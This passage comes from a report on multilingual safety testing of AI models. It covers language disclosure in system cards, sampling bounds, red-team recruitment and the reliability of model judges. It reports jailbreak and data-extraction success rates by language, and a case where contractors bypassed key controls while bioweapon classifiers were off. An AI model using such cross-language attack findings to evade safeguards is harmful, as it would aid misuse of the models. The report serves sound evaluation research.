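| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | Not offered |

Fable 5.1 had the highest rate of the five models on the API and almost the lowest on Claude.ai. A company that builds a Hindi health service on the API should not rely on the Claude.ai figure unless it adds comparable instructions. Both columns exclude other safeguards Anthropic applies in production, so users may encounter a lower rate.

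Each figure pools all seven languages. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's API rate was higher than Opus 5's mostly because of requests about illegal substances, where the model often refused the explicit request and then gave related practical detail. Anthropic does not break the difference down by language, so this behavior could be equally common in all seven or concentrated in one or two.

A pooled rate can be much lower than the rate in one language. If each of the seven languages supplied an equal share of the prompts, the rate of harmful answers on Claude.ai could have been at most about 3.3% in any language. That is seven times the pooled rate of 0.47%, and it would mean that every harmful answer was in the same language. This limit is fairly reassuring, but the 37% limit that the same calculation gives for the API is not.

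These ceilings assume an equal number of prompts in each language, but Anthropic does not say how many it used in each. If only 2% of the prompts had been in Hindi, the Hindi rate could be over 20% and still be consistent with the Claude.ai figure. Such extreme results are unlikely, but readers cannot rule them out without the results or the number of prompts for each language.

The language names alone don't show which varieties of Arabic Anthropic used, or whether the Hindi prompts were in Devanagari, Latin letters or both. All seven are major languages with plenty of written data, unlike low-resource languages such as Zulu and Xhosa, for which the evidence of safety is weakest.

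### Tests with no stated language

Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 in longer conversations. Its policy experts wrote a description of a user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model played the user. Anthropic does not name any language in its account of this method. The tables for single requests have a note that they include all tested languages, but the tables for longer conversations have no such note.

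The seven-language claim applies to single requests, not to longer conversations, where the model did worst. For suicide and self-harm, 99.3% of its answers to single risky requests on the API were harmless, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations. On Claude.ai the figures were 100% and 94%. The two measures are not the same, and the 60% figure has a margin of error of 14 points.

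A new set of conversations about influence operations, with ten conversations for each of 16 scenarios, raises the same problem. In one kind of scenario, the simulated user wants to adapt a government's propaganda for new audiences. Real users doing this may well want the text in another language, so testing only in English could miss a large part of the risk.

Anthropic similarly doesn't mention a language in its account of how two outside companies tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Most readers would probably assume the testing was in English, but that is a guess. Anthropic does report how much testing the companies did. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts. Such figures were missing for GPT-4o's 45 languages, but Anthropic's account shows that labs can publish them.

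The list of seven languages also applies to only one model. Anthropic released a successor on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The successor has its own system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A lab can change its tests between versions, so a buyer of Fable 5.2 needs to check that card for the languages tested.

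### GPT-6 Astra and the two labs compared

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has detailed sections on tests for harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection. It describes these tests by subject, difficulty and kind of attacker, but does not name any language. Some tests use difficult conversations drawn from real use of OpenAI's products. Those conversations may well include several languages, since people use ChatGPT in many, but the system card does not break them down by language.

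To test GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks, OpenAI used attacks written by other AI models, including one called GPT-Red. Half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that had played no part in training, which is a good way to check whether GPT-6 Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks. OpenAI does not report whether the attackers wrote in languages that the safety training had left out, which would have made this a check on languages too.

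The table applies the four counts to the three models. "Not stated" refers only to the part of the card named in the cell.

| | GPT-4o (August 2024) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported languages | No list | Launch pages in languages including Hindi and Thai | "Multilingual", with no list in the model description |
| Languages testers speak | 45, unnamed | Not stated in the safety overview | Not stated in the description of crowd workers |
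| Languages of safety tests | About 20, unnamed, for the voice classifier | Not stated for harmful requests, jailbreaks or prompt injection | Seven, named, for single requests; not stated for longer conversations |
| Safety results by language | English against all others, for the voice classifier | Not stated for harmful requests, jailbreaks or prompt injection | One pooled score for all seven |

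A lab may have run a test even where the entry is "Not stated", because a test could easily go unnoticed. The number of languages in GPT-4o's voice test, for example, appears only in a note to one version of the card. Labs also revise their cards. OpenAI changed GPT-6 Astra's card several times in its first month, correcting some health scores and adding appendices on other models.

A lab may have a good reason to withhold results for individual languages. If a table showed that safeguards fail most often in Javanese, for example, attackers would know where to start. But attackers can find this out themselves with little effort, as Yong and colleagues argued when they published their translation attack on GPT-4 in 2023. A lab worried about the risk could still publish the languages it tested, the number of prompts in each and the lowest score, without saying which language received it. It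 could also show the full results to an outside assessor under a confidentiality agreement.

Published research covers little of what labs leave out. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the field centred on English, with very little attention given even to other languages that have plenty of data.

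### What laws and commitments require

Two American state laws, a European code and a set of voluntary commitments now apply to what labs publish, but none requires a lab to test in any particular language.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report with each new model, listing the languages it supports. The number of supported languages is the least informative of the four counts for judging safety. Anthropic appears to be responding to this requirement when it says that Claude is multilingual, without naming any languages. The remark comes next to a statement that Claude produces only text, and the law also requires developers to report the types of output.

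SB 53 also requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part, but it does not require them to say which languages the assessments used. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers events such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, so dangerous medical advice given in Hausa to one person would fall outside it.

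New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty includes a minimum set of test languages, so a developer could comply with a framework that covers only English if it met the other requirements.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It includes a form for describing the data used for training, testing and validation, with language as one suggested detail. The EU's AI Office can ask for the form, but companies do not have to publish it, so the office may learn more about a model's languages than users can. The code also requires thorough safety evaluations for the most capable models, but does not specify languages for them.

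The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 address language testing most directly. Companies that signed them at India's AI summit promised to strengthen multilingual evaluations and to take more account of the settings in which people use AI. The promise is voluntary, so a user who finds that a signatory never tested its model in Tamil cannot enforce it. But it gives customers and journalists a reason to ask each signatory which languages it has added to its tests since February, which harms it tested for in each, and what it found.

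## Choosing languages and finding people to test in them

A lab that wants to test in more languages has to decide which to add, how thoroughly to test each one and who will do the work. These decisions affect one another. For example, a lab might give Khmer high priority but find no Khmer speaker who knows enough biology to test whether the model helps with biological weapons.

### Three tiers of languages

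In its July 2026 brief on weapons and cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum suggests sorting languages into three tiers, because no lab can test thousands of them in depth. Labs would run full evaluations in high-priority languages and basic ones in a second group. For low-resource languages, they would set a minimum level of safety and fund targeted research. The forum does not say how many languages belong in each tier or how many prompts a full evaluation needs, so two labs could follow this advice and do very different amounts of work.

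The criteria for the top tier are number of speakers, presence of people likely to misuse a model, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources. Because safety training carries over better between related languages, a lab that already tests in Polish will probably learn less from adding Czech than from adding Khmer.

The criteria can conflict. Nigerian Pidgin, for example, has many speakers but few resources. Ranking by resources also favours languages like French, for which test material and experts are easy to find, over languages in which safeguards may be weaker. The forum separately lists low-resource status as a factor in choosing languages, but it does not say how to weigh the two. A lab should at least record why it put each language in its tier, because being unable to find testers is a very different reason for testing less than expecting few people to misuse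 the model in that language.

The forum wants labs to cover more languages for jailbreaks and other deliberate attacks than for ordinary use, because an attacker can pick any language, including one that few customers write in. Few of OpenAI's customers probably write in Scots Gaelic, yet it was among the languages in which GPT-4 was most vulnerable to jailbreaks in Yong and colleagues' test.

### Most speakers or the weakest language

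Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful prompts in each of 44 languages and to 45% in one other language. The average is (44 × 1% + 45%) ÷ 45, or about 2%. If a lab published only this average, its model would appear safe in all 45 languages.

If the lab weights the average by use, the weak language barely affects it. If one user in 1,000 writes in that language, the weighted average is 1.04%. Bringing the weak language level with the others would lower this to 1%, while halving the rate in the other 44 would lower it to 0.54%. By this measure, the lab should leave the weak language alone and work on the 44 where it already does well.

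An attacker can choose which language to use, so the relevant figure is the highest rate in any language. That figure stays at 45% until the lab fixes the weak language. The 45% rate also applies to people who speak only that language.

The repair would hinder attackers less if they had other methods that worked. An attacker who can succeed with a long conversation in English, as Marx and Dunaiski often did, has little need of a rare language, so the lab might prevent more misuse by first fixing the weakness to long conversations. The repair would still help people who speak the language. When a lab adds a language to its list, it therefore needs to say which of these aims the language serves.

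### What a clean result can show

A lab also has to decide how many prompts to send in each language. If a model fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%. When the number of prompts, *n*, is large, 3/*n* gives nearly the same answer.

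| Prompts sent, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 47 | 6.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A lab that sends 100 harmful prompts in Tamil and gets no harmful answers can therefore put the overall rate of harmful answers in Tamil below about 3%. If the prompts are split equally among ten kinds of harm, only ten are about self-harm, and the model could still give harmful answers to about a quarter of self-harm requests. Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. To put the rate below 1% for each policy area in each language, a lab would need about 33,600 prompts, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

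These bounds assume that the prompts are a random sample of the requests the lab is worried about. Ten rewordings of one request are much weaker evidence than ten different requests. The bounds also apply only to the kind of prompt tested, so 300 safe answers to single messages do not bound the failure rate in long conversations.

Small samples are much better at finding serious weaknesses than at ruling out slight ones. If a model fails on 45% of prompts in a language, a lab that tries ten prompts has a 99.7% chance of seeing at least one failure. The chance drops to about 10% if the model fails on only 1% of prompts. Where the lab does see a failure, it could send more prompts in that language to check how often the model fails.

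This makes the forum's broad coverage for attacks more practical. Suppose a lab can run 4,000 prompts. If it spreads them evenly over 100 languages, each language gets 40, and a clean result gives an upper bound of about 7% in each. The lab could instead send ten prompts in each of the 100 languages and 300 more in each of ten priority languages. It would then very probably find any language with a severe weakness, and a clean result would give a bound of about 1% in each priority language.

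The short test works only if the model interprets the prompts correctly. A lab should count unclear answers separately. If a language produces many of them, as Hmong did with GPT-4, the lab should treat that language as untested.

### Four ways to find testers

A lab can find testers by building its own roster, hiring through a contractor firm, taking part in a public exercise or working with a local community. OpenAI's Red Teaming Network is one such roster. *AI Safety Red Team Specialist (English & Bengali)* (2026) is an advert from OpenTrain, a contractor firm. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a public exercise. *Amplify Initiative* (2025) describes a community project in which Google Research and Makerere University in Uganda asked African professionals to write test questions.

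| | Who takes part | Reward | Secrecy | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's network | Applicants OpenAI selected; applications closed in December 2023 | Pay for time spent | Confidentiality agreement | OpenAI publishes many findings in system cards |
| OpenTrain advert | Experienced red teamers fluent in English and Bengali, in any country | $20–22 an hour | Advert names no client | Not stated |
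| Singapore, 2024 (IMDA) | 54 experts in person and 308 people online | Points for each accepted flaw | Public report; model names hidden from testers | 3,222 accepted flaws |
| *Amplify Initiative* | 155 professionals in five African countries | Pay or certificates, and credit as authors | Public dataset | 8,091 test questions |

The last two yields measure different things. In Singapore, each flaw was a model's answer that annotators had accepted as biased. The African dataset contains questions that its writers thought likely to cause a harmful answer, so its total doesn't show how often a model fails.

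### Rosters and contractor firms

OpenAI listed languages and linguistics among the fields it wanted in its network, and did not require technical skill or experience with AI. Its criteria included fluency in more than one language, but OpenAI did not specify which languages. Someone who spoke French and English qualified on this point, so a lab could fill a roster this way and still have nobody to test in Hausa. When applications closed, OpenAI said it would consider reopening them.

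A member who gave ten hours a year could send about 300 prompts at two minutes each, enough to establish the 1% bound for one kind of harm in one language. Members' work could also stay confidential indefinitely, so a tester who found that a model gave dangerous medical advice in Igbo might not be free to warn Igbo speakers.

Contractor firms can supply more hours. OpenTrain's July 2026 Bengali advert is for at least 20 hours a week. A hundred hours at the top rate would cost $2,200 before any fee to the firm, so testers' pay is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large lab.

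The firm offered the same rate for Odia, a language of eastern India. It offered $24–36 an hour for French, although that advert asked for only intermediate experience and the Bengali and Odia adverts asked for expert experience. These are only three adverts for somewhat different jobs, but a lab that pays Bengali testers less than French ones should expect more trouble finding good Bengali testers.

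The requirements also limit what such testers will find. Testers must explain risks clearly in written English, which rules out people who know local Bengali usage well but write poor English. Applicants can be from anywhere in the world and do not have to say in the application where they have lived. Someone raised in London could meet the language requirement and test for transfer flaws, but might miss an insult that people in Dhaka would recognise at once.

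### Singapore's public challenges

Singapore held its first challenge in November and December 2024. Research institutes in nine Asian countries helped choose the 54 experts, who came from fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. The 308 online testers came from seven countries. The Frontier Model Forum reports over 350 participants and more than 1,000 elicited stereotypes. IMDA itself counted 1,335 accepted flaws from in-person testing and 1,887 from online testing.

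Before testing began, the experts met online to share examples of bias and vote on which kinds mattered most in their countries. They started from a list that researchers had drawn up for the United States. Indian participants ranked caste first, although it was not on the list. Vietnamese participants said that age bias in Vietnam tends to work against the young. A lab that only translated the American list would have missed caste and might have looked for bias against the old rather than the young.

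Some of the flaws would also have been hard for an outsider to spot. In one case, a model wrote a scene with three Singaporean prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. The text contains no slur or hostile remark, so a reader has to know both the names and the stereotypes to notice the problem.

Annotators accepted 49.2% of the answers that in-person testers flagged in English and 67.2% of those flagged in regional languages. IMDA calls these success rates, but they don't show how often the models gave harmful answers, because they exclude answers that testers did not flag. The gap may partly reflect testers' better judgement in their own languages. IMDA says testers' language skills influenced the results and treats the findings as indicative.

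The invited experts each produced about 25 accepted flaws in half a day (IMDA says about 30), while the online testers each produced about six over 12 days. Annotators accepted 60% and 61% of the two groups' flagged answers. This suggests that a lab can recruit more widely without getting worse reports, although each person may contribute less. IMDA does not say how many hours the online testers worked, so the gap in flaws found per hour could be smaller than it looks.

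Even an exercise of this size covered each country thinly. India's experts tested in Hindi and Singapore's in Malay, and Tamil was available only online. Japan sent six people. They came from two universities, a national research centre for language models, the government's AI safety institute and a deep-learning association (University of Tokyo, 2024). Six people could hardly represent all the ways people speak Japanese, and IMDA acknowledges the same limit for every country.

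IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a second challenge, held in January 2026. Institutes in 14 countries each nominated five people proficient in English and a regional language, which would give 70 participants, though IMDA counts more than 80. This time they tried to extract protected data from simulated apps, in English and 12 regional languages including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

IMDA sorted the attacks into four kinds. Two kinds succeeded clearly more often in regional languages than in English, by 11 and 31 percentage points, and a third succeeded about equally often. Attacks that relied on social norms and authority succeeded less often in regional languages, at 26% compared with 38% in English. A lab that tries only one kind of attack could therefore put a language in the wrong tier.

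Weaknesses also differed between regional languages. Vietnamese testers quickly found a weakness in their own apps, but did not get comparable results when they tried Vietnamese prompts on apps set up in other languages, such as Malay. This is a reason to test in more than one Southeast Asian language.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a short summary of the event, describes a participant who needed over an hour and 58 techniques to extract data from an app in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer. This is one person's experience with one app, and the participant may have learned something in the first language that helped in the second.

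### Open contests as a way to recruit

A lab can also use a public exercise to find testers to hire. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an American exercise open to any adult resident. After 457 people enrolled, the organisers chose a team for a more intensive event from the 30 highest scorers. A lab could do the same in Bengali. It would choose people by how well they performed, including some with no formal experience, and would learn how much testers differ before relying on one of them.

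Large contests can find flaws cheaply. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs them, reported 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes in a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute. The prizes totaled $171,800, or about $2.80 per success. But contestants competing for a common prize have little reason to test in a language that makes winning harder. IMDA avoided this problem in 2026 by giving a small prize to the best regional-language tester from each country, so Lao testers, for example, competed for that prize only with one another.

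### The Amplify Initiative

The African project looked for people who knew both a subject and a language. Its organisers trained 259 professionals in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda, including nurses, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. Of these, 155 wrote questions for the final dataset, averaging about 52 each. A lab planning something similar should probably train many more people than it needs.

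The questions cover topics that an American test set would be unlikely to include, such as widow inheritance in Malawi and cleaning teeth with charcoal in Uganda. Many combine a local belief with a request for advice, which helps testers find local harms because a model may repeat a dangerous belief even when nobody is trying to trick it.

But more than 60% of the 8,091 questions are in English, so the African-language part is smaller than readers might assume from the total. The other six languages are Akan, Chichewa, Igbo, Luganda, Nigerian Pidgin and Swahili. Akan has almost 900 questions, nearly 11% of the total, and the other five average fewer than 500 each.

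*Amplify Initiative* gives an unusually frank account of its recruitment problems. Experienced professionals were often too busy, so the team recruited younger ones with advanced degrees and at least three years' work experience, and the quality of the questions dropped slightly. Many participants would have been more comfortable speaking than writing. Payment is also harder to arrange in some countries, and the team thought legal requirements might prevent direct payment in Brazil.

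Some Ugandan participants feared repercussions for writing questions about sexual orientation. A lab might see few flaws on that subject only because testers avoided it. Crediting contributors by name rewards some but could make others more afraid, so a lab should let testers choose anonymity and ask them which subjects they left out.

### Scarce experts and weak vetting

Testing in biology or cyber security requires knowledge that few native speakers have. The Frontier Model Forum calls native fluency necessary but not sufficient in high-risk fields, and recommends combining it with subject expertise. With 20 languages in the top tier and four fields (chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber), a lab would need testers for 80 combinations of language and field. It would want at least two people for each, since testers in the same language can differ widely in skill.

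A lab can pair a biologist with a native speaker who isn't a biologist, but then the speaker sees dangerous material and can't judge how dangerous it is. Each translator or outside translation service also adds another way for the material to leak. Export controls may also prevent a lab from showing some questions to testers in other countries. The forum suggests working with government AI safety institutes, which can bring together local experts and provide secure facilities.

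Recruiting widely makes vetting harder. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to the models without these classifiers, and most could hold open-ended conversations with a model. Outside vendors had vetted them, often too weakly to stop someone seeking help with a biological weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

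Anthropic later used a Claude model to search the conversations and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from its own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web does not break these figures down by language. If the Claude model was worse at recognising harm in Amharic, for example, the search would have been less reliable in that language.

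In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks without the biological classifiers. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it has since asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

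Most of these 50,000 people were probably not testing languages, and the failure is no reason to stop recruiting widely. Much language testing needs no special access. Someone looking for caste stereotypes in Hindi, for example, can use the public product with every safeguard on. A lab can recruit many people for that work and reserve models with reduced safeguards for a small group it has vetted itself. The drawback is that the larger group cannot tell whether the model or a classifier stopped a harmful answer.

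### When machines can replace people

Machine translation is a good substitute for native speakers when the attacker would use it too. Someone who speaks only English and wants to get past a model's safeguards in Zulu will probably paste the request into a translation tool, as Yong and colleagues did, so a machine-translated prompt is more realistic than a native speaker's. Machine translation also suits the short test of many languages, where the aim is to find severe weaknesses quickly.

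Translation is much less suitable for judging whether ordinary speakers are safe. The Frontier Model Forum warns that translated tests can contain unnatural wording, change the meaning and miss local harms. Checking translations for errors helps, but it can leave too few prompts. Marx and Dunaiski's automatic filter left only 47. Even if a model failed on none of them, its true failure rate could still be 6%.

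Many languages have no machine translation tool. *Amplify Initiative* cites a finding that, as of June 2024, the translation services with the widest coverage handled fewer than 50 of the 1,500 to 2,000 languages spoken in Africa. For Singapore's 2026 challenge, the organisers translated the tasks by machine where tools existed, and the partner institutes then reviewed the translations. This was sensible, because it takes far less of a native speaker's time than writing everything from scratch.

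Automated red teaming, in which one model attacks another, is most useful for repetition. IMDA found that a model could refuse a prompt on one attempt and leak data on another, and recommends sending each prompt several times with small changes. A program can do this overnight in every language the attacking model writes well, but it is much less useful in other languages, where the attacks may be as garbled as a poor translation.

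Human testers can supply the examples that an automated testing program works from. IMDA plans to turn the 2024 results into automated tests because human testing and grading take so many resources. To make the results easier to automate, it limited testers to three messages and gave the most points for flaws that needed only one. The tests will therefore contain few of the long conversations in which models fail most often. A lab that wants to automate long conversations needs to pay people to hold them first and let those people choose the subjects, because a program that starts from an American list of biases will not test for caste until someone adds it.

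## Grading answers in languages the lab's staff cannot read

When a lab tests a model in a language its staff cannot read, such as Telugu, it still has to find out which answers are harmful. The same problem arises in triage when an outside report quotes an answer in such a language. The lab can search the answers for refusal phrases, use another model to judge them, or pay native speakers to read them. The choice of method can change the result. On one set of 400 Japanese answers, a model judge rated 10% unacceptable, while human graders rated 20% unacceptable.

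That example comes from *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which reports a joint test by government AI safety institutes, led by Singapore. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated over 6,000 prompts in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. A third model graded the answers, and people then graded them again. Both marked whether each answer was acceptable (safe and relevant) and whether it was a refusal.

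### Searching for refusal phrases

The cheapest method is a program that looks for phrases such as "I cannot help" and counts any answer without one as a failure to refuse. It works only if models refuse in the expected words. In the joint test, models answering in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended not to refuse directly, which the graders attributed to politeness. Farsi refusals often began with an explanation, and some offered a lawful alternative without saying no. A phrase search would count many of these refusals as failures to refuse.

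It would also pass some harmful answers. Several Malay answers began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. In French, a model that was supposed to protect a password refused to reveal it, then gave the real password as an example of what the password was not.

A model may not answer in the language of the prompt. One of the two models replied in English to more than 75% of the Telugu prompts. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin, so a list of Cantonese refusal phrases would have been little use for detecting refusals.

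Nonsensical answers cause a different grading error. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* describes a test in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin in which one model sometimes repeated the prompt and another repeated a Yoruba greeting. A search for refusal phrases counts these answers as failures to refuse, while a grader who looks only for harm counts them as safe.

### Asking a model to judge

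A model judge grades an answer using the prompt and the grading rules. It can recognise an unusually worded refusal, but only if it is proficient enough in the language. In the joint test, the most common cause of disagreement between the judge and people was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge often graded such answers as acceptable because of the warning, in English as well as other languages.

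Other errors were more language-specific. In Farsi, the judge recognised refusals only when they came at the beginning of an answer. It also missed dangerous details in Farsi answers that were otherwise safe, and gave different verdicts on the same story when the hero had an Afghan name in Farsi and a Western name in English.

Newer judges have similar trouble. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,500 answers from five models in six African languages. Three native speakers per language labelled each answer as harmful, refused or deflected. A deflected answer neither refuses nor gives the harmful content, usually because the model misunderstood the request. The table shows how often three model judges chose the same label as most of the native speakers.

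| Judge | Amharic | Chichewa | Hausa | Igbo | Swahili | Yoruba | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 66.1% | 69.5% | 57.8% | 79.8% | 60.6% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 62.6% | 71.2% | 75.7% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 67.3% | 69.5% |
| Opus 5 | 60.1% | 67.6% | 73.6% | 67.1% | 72.0% | 69.0% | 68.2% |

The two newer judges did slightly better overall but worse in Swahili, so a lab that upgrades its judge needs to recheck it in each language. Agreement was lowest in Amharic, possibly because models handle its script poorly.

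Some of these disagreements may be harmless. If a judge confuses a refusal with a deflection, the harmful-response rate stays the same. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) had a judge make the simpler choice between safe and unsafe, and compared it with native speakers using Cohen's kappa. This measure allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge's kappa was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi, which is strong agreement. A model judge can therefore work well outside English, but a lab has to confirm this for each language.

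Researchers often use a model to grade answers in a language without checking its grades in that language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource work. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but that language was sometimes English. Of the four papers on safety or toxicity, three reported no check at all.

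### How far machine and human grades differed

Vij and colleagues give the overall share of judgements on which the model judge and the human graders disagreed.

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary of the exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, highlighted errors in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. However, the largest gap was in Japanese, which has plenty of training data.

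The table does not reliably show which languages are hardest to grade, because the institutes did not use the same prompts in all of them. Jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English test that included them, but the Cantonese and Farsi tests had none. The figures also combine judgements about harm with judgements about refusals. In French, the judge and the human graders agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, so most of the 8.3% disagreement probably concerns refusals.

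For Japanese, the detailed results separate the two. Each column below covers 400 answers from one model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of those, also rejected by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers wrongly rejected by the judge | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals, according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Of those, recognised by the judge | 67 | 150 |

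The judge caught 52 of the 111 unacceptable answers, or 47%. The Japanese team considered it promising as a screening tool. That seems right if the aim is to collect examples of harmful answers, since every answer the judge rejected was unacceptable. But a lab that relied on this judge to clear a model would have missed more than half of the unacceptable answers. The true share missed may be higher, because the human graders could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them.

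### What the joint test found about the models

Human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Results in other languages were usually somewhat worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English results. English was not always the safest language, and it did worse than other languages on privacy.

Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five categories. In Japanese, attacks succeeded 63.7% of the time on one model and 33% on the other, compared with 26.3% and 23% in English. For 127 attacks, the outcome differed between Korean and English because the model's answer changed. Of these, 98 succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English. In French, both models resisted more than 90% of attempts with one attack technique but only 20% with another.

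Vij and colleagues treat these findings as indicative. They tested two models, based the results on a single run per language and used translated prompts from public test sets. They ran the tests before February 2025, so the safety rates are weak evidence about current models.

Most languages had few human graders, and a single native speaker graded all the Telugu answers. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

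Native speakers also need grading rules that suit the place the prompts were written for. The Cantonese prompts were written for Hong Kong, but the grader applied the law and customs relevant to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One request for copyrighted text therefore counted as harmless, because the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada. The same grader had to accept an answer with details on making a fake video of a public figure because the guidelines allowed it if the answer included a warning, a rule the grader thought questionable. For biology or cyber security, graders also need the subject expertise that the Frontier Model Forum recommends for testers.

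### Separate marks in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

The Yoruba and Pidgin study, from October 2026, used human graders, who marked harm and comprehension separately. The researchers compiled 400 English prompts about harms relevant to Nigeria, 228 of them new and 172 from existing test sets. Translators then translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Six models answered the prompts in all three languages, and two native speakers per language graded the answers.

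Kappa between the two graders ranged from 0.64 to 1.00, above the researchers' minimum of 0.60. The graders disagreed about harm on 2.5% of Yoruba answers, 4.4% of English ones and 4.7% of Pidgin ones. They agreed perfectly on refusals, but this is weaker evidence of reliability because a program had flagged likely refusals before they checked them. The researchers settled the remaining disagreements.

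The published rates come from a 30% sample, or 120 answers per model in each language. For a rate of 40%, a sample of that size gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba | Harmful, Pidgin | Understood, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 28% | 48% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 92% | 12% | 98% |
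| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 72% | 23% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 8% | 46% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 8% | 28% | 87% |

According to the study's abstract, attacks succeeded more often in the Nigerian languages for most models. The table supports this for Pidgin, where the success rate rose for four of the six models, but in Yoruba it rose for only two.

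Qwen3 and Gemini both had low harmful-response rates in Yoruba, but for different reasons. Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 1% of the prompts but understood only 8%, so the test provides almost no evidence about its safety in Yoruba. Gemini understood 92%, refused 55% and gave harmful answers to 6%, which is much better evidence that its safeguards worked.

Most of the overall increase in Pidgin came from prompts about cultural stereotypes, where the rate rose from 26% in English to 44%. The rate for requests for harmful instructions was 27% in both languages, so a lab that tested only those requests would have found no gap.

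The comprehension marks are also flawed. The graders marked GPT-4o mini as understanding 50% of the English prompts and 72% of the Yoruba ones, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of the English prompts and almost none of the Yoruba ones, so the graders probably marked many of its refusals as showing no understanding. They cannot have done this consistently, because Gemini refused 69% of the English prompts and scored 98% for comprehension.

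A lab can avoid this by testing comprehension separately. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked models to summarise, in English, the aim of each harmful request. Four small models identified the aim of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0–48.4% of those in four lower-resource languages.

### Illustration 1: comprehension failure mistaken for safety

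Suppose a model understands 28 of 100 harmful prompts and answers 14 of those harmfully. Its harmful-response rate is 14% overall but 50% among the prompts it understood.

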